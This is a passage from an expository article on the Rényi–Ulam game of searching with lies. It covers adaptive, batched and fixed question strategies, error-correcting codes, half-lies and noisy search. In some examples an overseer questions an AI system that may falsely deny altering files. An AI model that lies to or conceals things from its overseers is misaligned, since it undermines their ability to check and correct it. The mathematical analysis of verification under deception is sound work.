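| Is it in 5–8? | Yes | Trusts it |
| Is it in 5–6? | No (a lie) | Keeps the answer on record |
| Is it in 7–8? | No | Discards both of these "no" answers and the "yes" to 5–8 |
| Is it in 5–8? | Yes | Trusts it |
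| Is it in 5–6? | Yes | Trusts it |
| Is it 5? | No | Keeps the answer on record |
| Is it 6? | Yes | Trusts it, and goes on asking about 6 |

After the contradiction, the questioner still has the "no" to 1–4 and can go straight to 5–8. Dhagat and colleagues do not mention reusing this answer, but their count of questions depends on it. If the questioner began again with 1–4, the lie would waste four questions instead of three, and the answerer could keep the search from ever finishing by lying in one answer out of four.

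With the answer reused, each lie wastes at most three questions, and each halving takes at most two. If the questioner asks q questions, the lies waste at most 3rq of them. The remaining (1 − 3r)q must cover log N halvings at two questions each, so q has to be about 2 log N/(1 − 3r). The exact figure that Dhagat and colleagues prove sufficient is

(2 log N + 1)/(1 − 3r), rounded up.

For a million items and r = 0.2, this is 103 questions, of which up to 20 may have false answers. The search can't end on a wrong number. Twenty halvings account for at most 40 questions. If the final number were wrong, at least one trusted "yes" would have been a lie, leaving at most 19 lies for the discarded groups, which would account for at most 57 more questions. The total is at most 97. The answerer could account for the other six only by giving more false "yes" answers to the wrong number, but each of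 these accounts for one question and uses up a lie that could have wasted three.

Each lie also adds three questions in rewind-if-error, a scheme that Gupta and colleagues describe in the language of codes. The questioner builds up a guess one binary digit at a time and asks three questions in each round: whether the guess so far is right and the next digit is 0, whether it is right and the next digit is 1, and whether the guess already contains a mistake. Exactly one of the three true answers is "yes". One lie in a round produces either no "yes" or two, so the questioner notices and leaves the guess unchanged, which wastes three questions. Two lies in a round can make the questioner add a wrong digit or delete a right one. Undoing that takes another round, so the two lies waste six questions. The scheme needs about 3 log N/(1 − 3r) questions in total, or 150 for a million items at r = 0.2.

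### The cost of approaching one third

As r approaches 1/3, the share of questions that make progress falls toward zero, and the number of questions needed grows without limit. The table gives the number of questions that the trusted-and-discarded strategy needs for a million items.

| Lie fraction r | Questions | Lies the answerer may tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 103 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 164 | 41 |
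| 0.3 | 410 | 123 |
| 0.32 | 1,025 | 328 |
| 0.33 | 4,100 | 1,353 |
| 0.333 | 41,000 | 13,653 |

Misjudging r slightly matters little to an overseer at the top of this table but a great deal at the bottom. Planning for 0.2 instead of 0.1 adds 44 questions. Planning for 0.33 instead of 0.32 adds more than 3,000, and the overseer still has no guarantee if the true share is 0.34.

Accepting a less exact result helps more than asking more questions. Gupta and Zhang studied a questioner who accepts a short list that is certain to contain the truth. For a list of two items, the tolerable share of lies rises from 1/3 to 3/7, or about 43%, and the odd-even ranking achieves this limit. At 40% lies, an overseer therefore can't identify the altered file among a million, but can narrow the search to two files and open both.

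Longer lists help less and less. For a list of ℓ items, Gupta and Zhang prove that no strategy can tolerate a larger share than

1/2 − 1/(2^(ℓ+2) − 2).

This is 7/15, or about 46.7%, for a list of three. The answerer can defeat the odd-even ranking strategy with a slightly smaller share of lies, about 46.3%. Gupta and Zhang left open whether some other strategy does better.

### One quarter, if the answerer sees the questions first

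If the questioner must ask all q questions at once, every item has a fixed pattern of q true answers. The answerer wins if some reply is close enough to the patterns of two different items. To prevent this, the questioner has to choose questions that make the patterns differ in as many places as possible.

With four items, the questioner can ask "Is it 3 or 4?", "Is it 2 or 4?" and "Is it 2 or 3?", and repeat the three questions as often as necessary. The true answers are no-no-no for item 1, no-yes-yes for item 2, yes-no-yes for item 3 and yes-yes-no for item 4. Any two of these patterns differ in two of the three places. To make two items equally plausible, the answerer would have to lie in half of the answers where they differ, which is a third of all the answers.

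The questioner can't keep this up with many items. If the true answer to some question is "yes" for s of the N items, the question separates s(N − s) pairs, which is at most N²/4. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs in all. Adding up over the q questions, an average pair differs in at most

q × N / (2(N − 1))

places. For four items this is the two thirds of the example, and for a million it is barely more than half. At least one pair differs in no more places than the average, so its two patterns agree in about half of their places. The answerer picks such a pair and tells the truth wherever the two patterns agree. Where they differ, the answerer follows one pattern half of the time and the other pattern the rest of the time. The reply then contradicts each item in about a quarter of the answers, and the questioner cannot choose between them. If r is 0.26, this works, give or take rounding, as soon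 as there are 26 items. Settling for a list of two doesn't help the questioner here, since the threshold for such a list is also 1/4.

If the share of lies r is below one quarter, the questioner can choose the sets at random. The true answers for any two items then differ on about half of the questions, and with enough questions q, it is very unlikely that any pair is far from this average. Once every pair differs on more than 2rq questions, only one item can match the replies with at most rq lies. For a million items and r = 0.2, a standard probability estimate shows that 1,343 questions are enough. This is far more than the 103 that are enough when the questioner can adapt, though sets chosen more cleverly may need fewer than random ones.

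Gupta and colleagues note that when the list of questions is fixed, the threshold is the same whether the answerer reads the whole list first or must reply to each question before seeing the next. The questioner has to be ready for every pattern of lies, including one the answerer hits on by luck. A fixed list lowers the share of lies the questioner can tolerate because it removes the chance to react to answers. A limited number of pauses to read the answers, if there are enough, brings that share back close to one third.

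## Must the questions be asked one at a time?

A questioner who asks every question at once can still find the item. If the answerer can tell only a fixed number of lies, asking this way takes few or no extra questions, and pausing once to read the answers removes the need for nearly all of the extras. If the answerer may lie in a fixed share of the answers, the questioner must pause several times to succeed when that share is nearly one third.

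### A fixed list is an error-correcting code

With a fixed list of questions, each item has its own pattern of true answers, and the questioner picks the item whose pattern is closest to the reply. This works against k lies exactly when any two patterns differ in at least 2k+1 places. After k lies, the reply differs from the true pattern in k places and from every other pattern in at least k+1. If two patterns differ in only 2k places, the answerer can make the reply equally close to both. Engineers call such a set of patterns an error-correcting code, and they call the smallest number of places where two patterns differ the code's distance.

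Whitty's *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula* gives an example with the numbers 0 to 15, seven fixed questions and one lie. The first four questions ask for the binary digits, and the other three ask about combinations of digits. Here is one such list, where the true number is 11 (1011 in binary) and the answer to question 3 is a lie.

| Question | Truth | Reply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the first digit 1? | Yes | Yes | A, B |
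| 2. Is the second digit 1? | No | No | A, C |
| 3. Is the third digit 1? | Yes | No | B, C |
| 4. Is the fourth digit 1? | Yes | Yes | A, B, C |
| 5. Do digits 1, 2 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s? | No | No | A |
| 6. Do digits 1, 3 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s? | Yes | Yes | B |
| 7. Do digits 2, 3 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s? | No | No | C |

Check A compares the answer to question 5 with the digits it asks about, and checks B and C do the same for questions 6 and 7. Here A passes, while B and C fail. Only question 3 belongs to both B and C but not to A, so its answer was the lie, and the number is 11 rather than 9. The three checks can fail in seven combinations, one for each question, and if none fails, the answerer told no lie.

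This is the Hamming code. Whitty finds the lie with a diagram called the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. The points stand for the questions, and for the list above the lines are 1-2-3, 1-4-7, 1-5-6, 2-4-6, 2-5-7, 3-4-5 and 3-6-7. A truthful reply has zero, three, four or seven "yes" answers. If there are three, they form a line, and if there are four, the three "no" answers form a line. In the table the "yes" answers are 1, 4 and 6, which do not form a line. Of the four "no" answers, 2, 5 and 7 form a line, so the remaining one, 3, is the lie.

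Each of the 16 numbers has eight possible replies, one truthful and seven with a single lie. Together these make up all 2^7 = 128 possible replies, so the list meets the volume bound exactly, and even a questioner who hears each answer before asking the next needs seven questions. The same method works for Ulam's million, because five checks can fail in 31 combinations, enough to identify a lie in any of the 20 questions about binary digits or the five check questions. The total of 25 equals the adaptive minimum, so with one lie the questioner gains nothing by waiting for answers.

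With two or more lies, fixed lists rarely meet the volume bound exactly. The only exceptions are lists that repeat one question to tell two items apart and the Golay code, which finds one of 4,096 items with 23 questions and three lies. In a more typical case, with 21 questions and two lies, the bound allows 9,039 items, but no fixed list can handle more than 6,941.

### Detecting a lie without correcting it

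A distance of k+1 is enough if the questioner only wants to know whether to rely on the answers, because k lies can't turn one item's pattern into another's. If the answers match an item's pattern exactly, that item is the correct one. If they match no pattern, at least one answer is false.

A questioner can detect a single lie about a 20-digit binary number by asking about each digit and also asking whether the number of 1s is odd. Any one lie makes the answers inconsistent. For a million items, the table compares fixed lists of questions that detect lies with the shortest adaptive searches that find the item despite lies.

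| Lies | Questions to detect them, fixed list | Questions to find the item despite them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 26 | 33 |

The same list of 25 questions can correct a single lie or detect two, but the questioner has to choose between these uses. If the answerer in the seven-question example lies about questions 3 and 4, only check A fails. A questioner who assumes a single lie blames question 5 and concludes that the number is 8, while one who only tests for consistency rejects the answers.

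If an eighth question asks whether an odd number of the seven true answers are "yes", the distance rises from three to four. The questioner can then correct one lie and recognise when there were two. The table of codes at codes.se uses this step in general, because one such question raises any odd distance by one.

Detection takes even fewer questions if the questioner works out which item the first 20 answers point to before asking the rest. The questioner then asks "Is it this item?" k times. If the item is wrong, at least one of the first 20 answers was a lie, and k false "yes" answers would bring the total to at least k+1, over the limit of k. So if every answer is "yes", the item is right. Detecting up to three lies this way takes 23 questions, ten fewer than finding the item despite them.

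The drawback is that a single lie leaves the questioner without a result. If the answerer may lie at most once, the questioner can then start again and trust every answer, but this takes 21 + 20 = 41 questions in total instead of 25. Detection therefore suits a questioner who expects lies to be rare. It also suits an overseer who would stop relying on an AI system after one proven false answer and does not need to know which answer it was.

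### One pause is nearly enough for a fixed number of lies

Suppose the questioner may ask one batch of questions, read all the answers, and then ask a second and last batch. Dumitriu and Spencer proved that, for any fixed k, the ratio between the largest possible search space with two batches and the largest with fully adaptive questions tends to 1 as q grows. They had expected the restriction to shrink the search space considerably. Nearly all the questions go into the first batch, and only about k log q, roughly enough to locate the k lies, go into the second.

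The case of 21 questions and two lies shows how the second batch works. Suppose there are 8,192 (2^13) items, more than any fixed list of 21 questions can handle. The first 13 questions ask for the item's binary digits. Whatever the reply, one item agrees with every answer, 13 items disagree with one answer, and 78 disagree with two. The second batch has eight questions, so there are 256 possible replies. Each remaining item needs its own set of these replies, made up of the truthful one and every reply the answerer could turn it into with the lies still available.

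| Lies already used | Items | Lies left | Replies per item | Replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 | 37 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 9 | 117 |
| 2 | 78 | 0 | 1 | 78 |

The total is 232, so there are enough replies, provided the questioner can arrange them without overlap. The item with two lies left gets the pattern of eight "no" answers, which two lies can turn into a reply with at most two "yes" answers. The eight-question version of the Hamming code has 14 patterns with exactly four "yes" answers, and any two of them differ in at least four places. The 13 items with one lie left each get one of these patterns. A single lie leaves at least three "yes" answers and can't make two of these items look alike. The other 78 items each need only one of the 102 unused replies, because the answerer has no lies left if one of those items is the truth.

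The general strategy uses the same imbalance. In *Two Batch Search with Lie Cost*, Ahlswede, Cicalese and colleagues first choose widely separated reply patterns for the items with lies left, crossing out every pattern too close to one already chosen. They then distribute the remaining patterns among the items with no lies left. In a long search, nearly all surviving items have no lies left, so the wide separation uses up almost none of the available patterns. The method also works when some lies count more than others toward the limit.

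Two batches of questions often match the adaptive minimum. With two lies and 2^m items, they do so for every m except 2 and 4. For one lie, *Correcting one error in channels with feedback* (Vorobyev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2023) compares the largest number of items each strategy can search, which need not be a power of two. Two batches do as well as full adaptivity with up to nine questions, but they handle 90 items instead of 92 with ten questions, and 580 instead of 584 with thirteen. The paper's three-batch strategy, which begins with a single question, matches full adaptivity for any number of questions.

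Dumitriu and Spencer left open whether a single batch is also as good in the limit, though they mildly leaned towards thinking it is. The answer matters little in practice, because for any fixed k, BCH codes, a standard family, come within a constant factor of the largest possible search space, so a fixed list needs at most a constant number of extra questions.

### Several pauses for a fixed share of lies

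If the answerer may lie in a fixed share of answers, a short second batch is no longer enough. The number of lies grows with the number of questions, so the questioner needs a long batch to find out which answers were false, and the answerer may lie in that batch too.

Gupta and colleagues proved that, for any ε above zero, the questioner can still tolerate a lie fraction of 1/3 − ε with a number of pauses that depends on ε but not on the size of the search space. The number of questions stays proportional to n, the number of binary digits needed to label the items.

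Gupta and colleagues also counted how much the questioner has to communicate. In the version with a sender and a receiver, the receiver sends back at each pause only enough bits to determine what the sender transmits next. Full feedback takes one bit for every bit received, which Haeupler, Kamath and Velingker had reduced to about two thirds of a bit without relying on chance. Gupta and colleagues need only a constant times log n bits of feedback for the whole search.

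Their protocol divides the search into about 1/ε stretches. As in the odd-even ranking, the aim is to make the three lowest tallies together rise by about one per question. At the start of each stretch the questioner looks at the tallies and chooses one of three methods:

1. If many items are level with the third-lowest, the questioner uses a fixed list in which any two patterns differ in about half of the places. All but a few items then collect contradictions in nearly half of the answers or more. The answerer can hold three items to a quarter each, so their combined tally rises too slowly, but those three also pull away from the crowd.
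2. Once the third item is clear of the crowd, the questioner concentrates on a fixed number of leading items. Naming them in full would take too many bits. The questioner instead names a few digit positions that tell the leaders apart, and gives each leader's digits there. This sorts all the items into groups with one leader in each. The questioner ranks the groups by tally and asks whether the truth is in the lowest group, an even-numbered group or another odd-numbered group. The patterns for these three possibilities differ from each other in two thirds of their places.
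3. When only two items are left, the questioner names one digit in which they differ and asks about it until the end. Every answer then contradicts one of the two.

The second method needs one refinement because a group may contain a huge number of items. If they all had the same pattern, many could stay tied with the group's leader. Each item in the lowest group therefore gets its own pattern, and any two of these patterns differ in a third of the places. The two lowest tallies together then gain about two thirds of a point per question, and all but a few items gain at least a third of a point.

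The first two methods can now be combined. Under either one, the sum of the two lowest tallies and the tally of a typical item in the crowd rises by about one per question. The questioner uses the fixed list only when the third item is level with the crowd, so the three leaders can't have fallen behind at those times.

The log n comes from naming digit positions. Naming one position out of 20 takes five bits, and naming one out of a million takes 20. But the result is about very long searches. For a million items n is only 20, and at that size the number of stretches and their length would matter far more than the saving in feedback.

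### Why the questioner can't manage with less

Gupta and colleagues also proved that any strategy that tolerates a fraction of lies above one quarter by a fixed amount needs at least a constant times log n bits of feedback. For each pair of items x and y, they consider an answerer who replies as if x were the truth until the answers have contradicted y as many times as the limit allows, and then replies as if y were the truth. We can treat the sequence of feedback bits the questioner sends during this attack as a colour assigned to the pair.

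If the questioner sends too few bits, there are few colours and many items, so Ramsey's theorem guarantees a large group of items in which every pair has the same colour. The questioner's feedback is always the same within that group, so the questions are effectively a fixed list, which can't tolerate lies in more than one quarter of the answers.

The number of pauses also has to grow as ε shrinks. Suppose there is only one pause. If it comes early, the answerer can give the same replies to the first batch whichever item is the truth. This makes the batch useless and takes at most one lie per question. The remaining questions form a fixed list, so lying in a quarter of them is enough. If the pause comes late, the answerer lies in a quarter of the first batch to keep three items level, and then needs to lie in only a third of the remaining questions.

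The questioner's best compromise is to pause after a tenth of the questions. Both attacks then require lies in 32.5% of all answers, and moving the pause in either direction lets one of them succeed with fewer lies. So no strategy with one pause can tolerate a higher fraction of lies. Gupta and colleagues extend the argument step by step to any number of pauses, and each number of pauses has its own limit below one third.

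### Using fewer questions

These results concern the share of lies a questioner can tolerate, but a strategy can tolerate many lies and still ask far more questions than necessary. For a fully adaptive questioner and a lie fraction r up to about 19%, the minimum number of questions in a long search is n/(1 − H(r)), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r). This equals the volume bound. At 5% lies, it is 1.40 questions per binary digit.

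Ruzomberka, Jang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* that when r is at most about 8%, a questioner can get as close as desired to this minimum with a number of feedback bits that doesn't depend on the length of the search. Getting closer takes more bits. The log n result implies that so little feedback can't raise the tolerable share of lies above one quarter, but it does shorten the search when lies are less common.

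Without feedback, the minimum number of questions is unknown. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, the standard guarantee for fixed lists, shows that 1.88 questions per digit are enough at 5% lies. *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes* (2026) strengthens the guarantee for linear codes, in which each question asks whether a chosen group of digits contains an odd number of 1s, as in the Hamming example. For a list of q questions, it increases the number of items that can be searched by a factor proportional to q. This saves only about log q questions, so a long search still needs 1.88 per digit under this guarantee.

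A questioner who accepts a list of candidates can get close to n/(1 − H(r)) questions at higher shares of lies too. Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback*, do this with a small chance of failure and an amount of feedback that becomes negligible compared with the number of questions. The questioner first asks for the digits with no protection, then asks which of those answers were false, then which answers in the second stage were false, and so on. Each stage is usually shorter than the last, and an ordinary code protects the final one.

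The questioner doesn't know how many lies fell in each stage, so they have to try every plausible combination, and each one can add candidates to the list. The length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the search space, but it grows very quickly as the number of questions approaches the minimum. Suppose the questioner wants the number of digits learned per question to be within 0.1 of the best possible. Ignoring an unknown constant in the exponent, the bound on the list is then more than e^150 candidates, far more than the million items in Ulam's problem.

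## Which questions and which kinds of lie make the search easier?

Most of the strategies so far need membership questions about arbitrary sets. After a few answers in Ulam's game, the best next question may be about half a million numbers that share only their tallies, and a person could ask it only by reading out the list. Simpler questions are easier to ask, but they lengthen the search and sometimes make it impossible. Restricting the answerer shortens the search, and an answerer who can lie in only one direction is much easier to question.

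### Simple questions in a fixed list

Suppose the questioner must submit 100 questions at once, each about one binary digit, and the lie fraction r is 0.1, so the answerer may lie ten times. To be sure of a digit, the questioner must ask about it 21 times. A hundred questions are therefore enough for four digits, which can distinguish 16 items.

Dhagat and colleagues prove that no other choice of bit questions does better. With five digits, at least one digit is asked about 20 times or fewer. The answerer says "no" to every question about the other four digits, and says "yes" to half of the questions about this one and "no" to the rest. Zero and the number whose only 1 is in that place then fit the answers equally well, and each contradicts at most ten of them.

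With q questions and k = ⌊rq⌋ lies, the questioner wins exactly when N is at most 2^⌊q/(2k+1)⌋. Asking more questions doesn't keep raising this limit, because the number of allowed lies also grows. At r = 0.1, the limit is either 16 or 32 for any q of 20 or more. For other values of r, it is roughly 2^(1/(2r)).

Comparison questions are weaker still. Only one comparison separates each pair of neighbours, such as "Is the number less than 4?" for 3 and 4. The questioner therefore has to ask all N − 1 comparisons 2k+1 times each, which limits N to q/(2k+1) + 1, or roughly 1/(2r). At r = 0.1, the limit is five items with 100 questions and six with 99. If there are six items and 100 questions, the answerer again picks a question that comes up at most 20 times, say "Is it less than 4?", and splits the answers to it evenly. It answers every other question with what is true of both 3 and 4.

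For a fixed list of questions about a million items, the highest proportion of lies at which the search still works is about one answer in 40 for bit questions, about one in two million for comparisons, and one in four for questions about arbitrary sets.

### Bit and comparison questions with pauses

A questioner who can wait for answers can find M binary digits despite up to k lies by asking about each digit until one answer has come up k+1 times. This takes at most (k+1)M + k questions. The questioner can submit the first k+1 questions about every digit as one batch, and then needs at most k more, one for each lie, to settle the digits with mixed answers.

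No strategy that uses only bit questions can guarantee success with fewer than (k+1)M + k questions. The answerer can defeat any shorter strategy by saying "no" to everything until one more "no" would settle the last open digit. By then the questioner has asked at least (k+1)M − 1 questions, at most k of them about that digit, and has at most k questions left. The answerer says "yes" to any of the remaining questions that concern the open digit, which could then still be 0 or 1.

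Comparison questions work much better when the questioner can wait for each answer before asking the next question. Rivest and colleagues showed that they then need at most k more questions than the volume bound. The table gives the number of questions for a million items.

| Lies | Arbitrary sets | Comparison questions | Bit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | at most 26 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | at most 31 | 62 |
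| 3 | 33 | at most 36 | 83 |

Dagan and colleagues also use only comparisons in their strategy for items with unequal probabilities.

The difference matters even more when the number of lies grows with the number of questions. At r = 0.1, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question raises the limit for bit questions from 32 items to 512, and asking more questions doesn't raise it further. Comparison questions have no such limit as long as r is below 1/3, the same threshold as for arbitrary sets. Comparisons do better because one can recheck an earlier one while the search moves forward, whereas a question about one digit reveals nothing about another.

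Dhagat and colleagues show this by adapting their strategy of trusted and discarded answers. An interval now needs two trusted answers, one for each end. Suppose the questioner trusts "at least 16" and "less than 32", and the answerer then says the number is less than 24. Before moving to 16–23, the questioner asks whether the number is less than 16. A "no" confirms the lower end of the new interval. A "yes" contradicts "at least 16", so the questioner discards the trusted pair and both new answers, because at least one of those four is a lie.

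Each lie therefore wastes at most four questions, and this version works for r below 1/4. It takes 2(log N + 1)/(1 − 4r) questions, which is 70 for a million items at r = 0.1. To raise the limit on r from 1/4 to 1/3, the questioner confirms each interval several times before halving it and saves the answer about the midpoint for later. Most contradictions then waste three answers instead of four. The bound for this version is 8 log N/(1 − 3r)² questions. At r = 0.2 that is about 1,000, compared with 210 for the simpler version, so it is worth using only when r is close to 1/4 or above it.

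If lies can never exceed a fraction r of the answers given so far, even bit questions, which ask about one binary digit of the item's number, work for any r below one half. The questioner repeats a question about one digit until half of the candidates would require more lies than the cap allows, then moves on to the next digit, keeping each candidate's lie count. For N items, this takes at most a constant times N^(log₂(1/(1−r))) questions, which is about 26,000 times the constant for a million items at r = 0.4.

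### Combining several facts in one question

With bit questions alone, the questioner can't search more than 512 items at r = 0.1, but with conjunctions of bit questions, the questioner can search any number. The trusted-and-discarded strategy in its original form asks such conjunctions. For numbers up to 63, for example, "Is it in 16–23?" means "Is the first binary digit 0, the second 1 and the third 0?" If the questioner has accepted a wrong first digit, the true answer to every later conjunction that includes it is "no", so the questioner soon detects the error.

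Dhagat and colleagues note that the exclusive or is even stronger. It lets the questioner ask whether an odd number of several statements are true, as in "Do digits 2, 5 and 9 contain an odd number of 1s?" Two numbers that differ in a single digit have different true answers to only one bit question, but any two different numbers have different true answers to exactly half of all possible odd-or-even questions. A well-chosen fixed list of these questions can therefore serve as an error-correcting code, and the questioner can ask them all without waiting for answers. However, the answerer has to get every digit right to answer truthfully, and an honest mistake counts as a lie.

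### Questions about a few intervals

Questions that combine a few intervals, such as "Is it in 1–300 or in 5,000–9,000?", are more flexible than comparisons but simpler to state than arbitrary sets. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (Cicalese and Rossi, 2017) studies how many intervals a question must combine to match the volume bound. An arbitrary set of 20-digit binary numbers takes about a million bits to write down, but four intervals take only 160, because the questioner gives just their eight endpoints.

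One interval per question is enough for one lie, but plain comparisons, whose intervals always start at the bottom of the range, are not quite enough. For two lies the questioner needs two intervals, except for a few sizes of search space. Cicalese and Rossi prove that four intervals are enough for three lies; the best earlier result was ten. For more lies, the known bound grows with the square of the number of lies, but the conjectured bound grows only in proportion to that number.

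Their method arranges the numbers in a circle and groups them into classes by how many answers contradict them, keeping each class together in a few stretches. With three lies there are at most twelve stretches: one of numbers with no contradictions, three with one, five with two and three with three. Four intervals can pick out up to half of each class, and up to two thirds of the last, so that either answer leaves the same arrangement of stretches. The questioner can therefore carry out Spencer's balancing strategy, asking about the complementary set if balancing takes more than two thirds of the last class. A search among 2^20 items with three lies still takes 33 questions.

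### Questions about small sets

A limit on the size of the sets is much more costly. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, give the example of finding one infected person when a laboratory can pool only a limited number of samples and a few of its tests may be wrong. If each question can cover at most s items, and N is large compared with s, the questioner needs about

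(k+1)N/s + log s

questions. For 1,000 items, sets of ten and two lies, the exact number is 303. For arbitrary sets, the volume bound is 18.

The answerer keeps saying "no". Each "no" contradicts at most ten items, and the questioner must rule out nearly every item, which takes three contradictions each. Allowing one more lie therefore adds about 100 questions, compared with only a few when the questioner can ask about any set. If the questioner can ask about only one item at a time, the number of questions needed is exactly (k+1)N − 1, or 2,999 in this example.

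The same calculation applies to an overseer who goes through files in groups of ten. A limit on how many items a question can cover has no effect once it reaches half of the items, because the questioner can replace a question about a larger set with one about the items outside it.

### Lies in one direction only

Someone with something to hide may deny what is true but have no reason to admit to what is false. When only one of the two answers can be a lie, the lie is called a half-lie. If only a "no" can be false, every "yes" is reliable. The game in which only a "yes" can be false is equivalent, with each question asking about the complementary set instead.

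A false "no" is possible only when the true answer is "yes", and in an efficient search that is the case for about half of the questions. The answerer therefore has about C(q/2, k) ways to place k lies instead of C(q, k), which is fewer by a factor of about 2^k. Each item can produce fewer answer sequences, so more items fit into the 2^q that exist. Dumitriu and Spencer (2002), in *The Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, give the result for any fixed k: as q grows, the largest possible search space approaches

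2^k × 2^q/C(q, k),

or 2^k times the size for ordinary lies.

Doubling the search space normally adds one question, so half-lies save only about one question per lie. For 2^20 items and one half-lie, a strategy of Cicalese and Mundici needs 24 questions instead of 25.

With few questions, the gain in items is larger than the formula suggests. The table gives the largest search space for a single lie. The adaptive figures come from Vorobyev and colleagues. *Non-adaptive and two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (Lebedev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for two batches and for fixed lists.

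| Questions | Any lie, adaptive | False "no" only, adaptive | False "no" only, two batches | False "no" only, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 7 | 16 | 36 | 29 | 18 |
| 8 | 28 | 66 | 53 | 36 |
| 9 | 50 | 121 | 97 | 62 |
| 10 | 92 | 223 | at least 177 | 112 to 117 |

With seven questions fixed in advance, the restriction helps little, because the Hamming code already handles 16 items when any answer may be the lie. A questioner who can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers more than doubles the number of items.

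Half-lies also arise in problems without a dishonest answerer. Rivest and colleagues studied how far a point can move in one direction before it crosses the first of k+1 boundaries. Each test checks whether the point has crossed one particular boundary at a given distance. A "yes" proves that the limit is nearer than that distance, but a "no" can mislead because the point may already have crossed a different boundary. They proved that this problem is equivalent to a search by comparisons with up to k false "no" answers.

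### An answerer who conceals but never falsely confesses

When lies make up a fixed share of the answers, an adaptive questioner can tolerate any share of half-lies (here, false "no" answers) below 100%, whereas the threshold for ordinary lies is one third (Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues, 2020, *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel*). A fixed list of questions gains much less from half-lies, because the number of questions needed per binary digit grows without limit once the share reaches one quarter.

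For example, suppose an overseer wants to know how many of three files an AI system altered. The system may falsely deny up to seven times in ten answers, but it never falsely confesses. The overseer asks ten times, "Did you alter more files than you have admitted so far?"

Suppose the system altered two files. It says "no" three times, then "yes", then "no" four more times, then "yes". It has now used all seven false denials and admitted to both files, so the true answer to the tenth question is "no". The number of "yes" answers equals the number of altered files. The count can't fall short, because at least three of the ten answers are true, and each true answer adds an admission until the count is complete. In general, the method distinguishes q − k + 1 possibilities with q questions and k false denials, here 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. It works only if the system never confesses falsely, because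 a false "yes" would raise the count by one and no later answer could lower it.

For larger searches, Deppe and colleagues first divide the items into groups and give each group its own pattern of true answers, with the same number of "yes" answers in every pattern. With four questions and two "yes" answers per pattern, there are six groups. If the questioner hears both "yes" answers, the group is known. If the questioner hears one, the answerer has lied exactly once, and three groups remain. If the questioner hears neither, all six groups remain, but the answerer has used two lies. The questioner always learns how many lies there were, and switches to the counting method once few enough items are left. In a long search, this takes about eight questions per binary digit if half the answers may be false, and about 260 if 90% may be.

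### Other lists of lies, and lies with different costs

Dumitriu and Spencer extend the game to questions with t possible answers, such as "Which of these three groups contains the item?", and to any list of permitted lies. Each entry in the list replaces one particular true answer with one particular false one. If the list has E entries and the answerer may lie k times, the largest search space approaches

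(t/E)^k × t^q/C(q, k)

as the number of questions grows. Ordinary yes-or-no lies have t = 2 and E = 2, and half-lies have E = 1, which gives the factor of 2^k. With three possible answers there are six possible lies, and an answerer who may tell only one of them leaves room for 6^k times as many items as one who may tell all six.

In the long run, the difficulty of the search depends only on how many kinds of lie are permitted, not on which ones. For example, an answerer who may swap A and B but always reports C truthfully is as hard to question as one who may say C in place of either A or B, because each has two permitted kinds of lie. When the questioner divides the items evenly, each true answer comes up equally often, so the answerer has an average of E/t possible lies per question, where E is the number of permitted kinds of lie and t is the number of possible answers.

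Ahlswede, Cicalese and Deppe's *Searching with lies under error cost constraints* gives each kind of lie a cost and limits the total. Suppose a false denial has cost 1, a false confession has cost 3, and the limit is 3. In a search of 100 questions, the answerer can place three false denials among 50 true "yes" answers in 19,600 ways, but can place one false confession among the 50 true "no" answers in only 50. The lies with the lowest cost therefore determine how many items the questioner can search. In the long run, the limit on the number of items is the same as if the answerer could tell three false denials and no false confessions. The questioner still has to guard against a false confession, but in a long search this takes up a negligible share of the answer sequences.

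## Does it matter whether errors are chosen or random?

A careless answerer makes errors at random. Noisy search models this by assuming that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p below one half, independently of the others, even when the questioner repeats a question. If no more than about 19% of the answers are false, a long search takes about the same number of questions whether the errors are random or chosen. Above that share, chosen errors require more questions. At 40%, a search among a million items takes about 690 questions if the errors are random, but no number of questions is enough if the answerer chooses them.

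### Weights instead of a lie budget

With random errors, no number of contradictions rules an item out for certain, because any run of bad luck is possible. The questioner instead gives each item a weight, which is the probability that it is the truth, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give each of the N items the weight 1/N.
2. Ask about a set that holds half of the total weight, or as close to half as possible.
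3. Multiply the weight of every item that fits the answer by 1 − p, and the weight of every item that the answer contradicts by p. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one item's weight reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error the questioner accepts.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, so the weights are always the correct probabilities given the answers so far. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces the method to Horstein, who in 1963 used it to send a number over a noisy line with perfect feedback. The sender repeatedly reports whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current weights.

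We can replay the four-item game in which the answerer kept both item 1 and item 3 possible until the end, this time with random errors and p = 0.2.

| Question and answer | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is it 1 or 2? Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Is it 1 or 3? Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Is it 1? No | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
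| Is it 2? No | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

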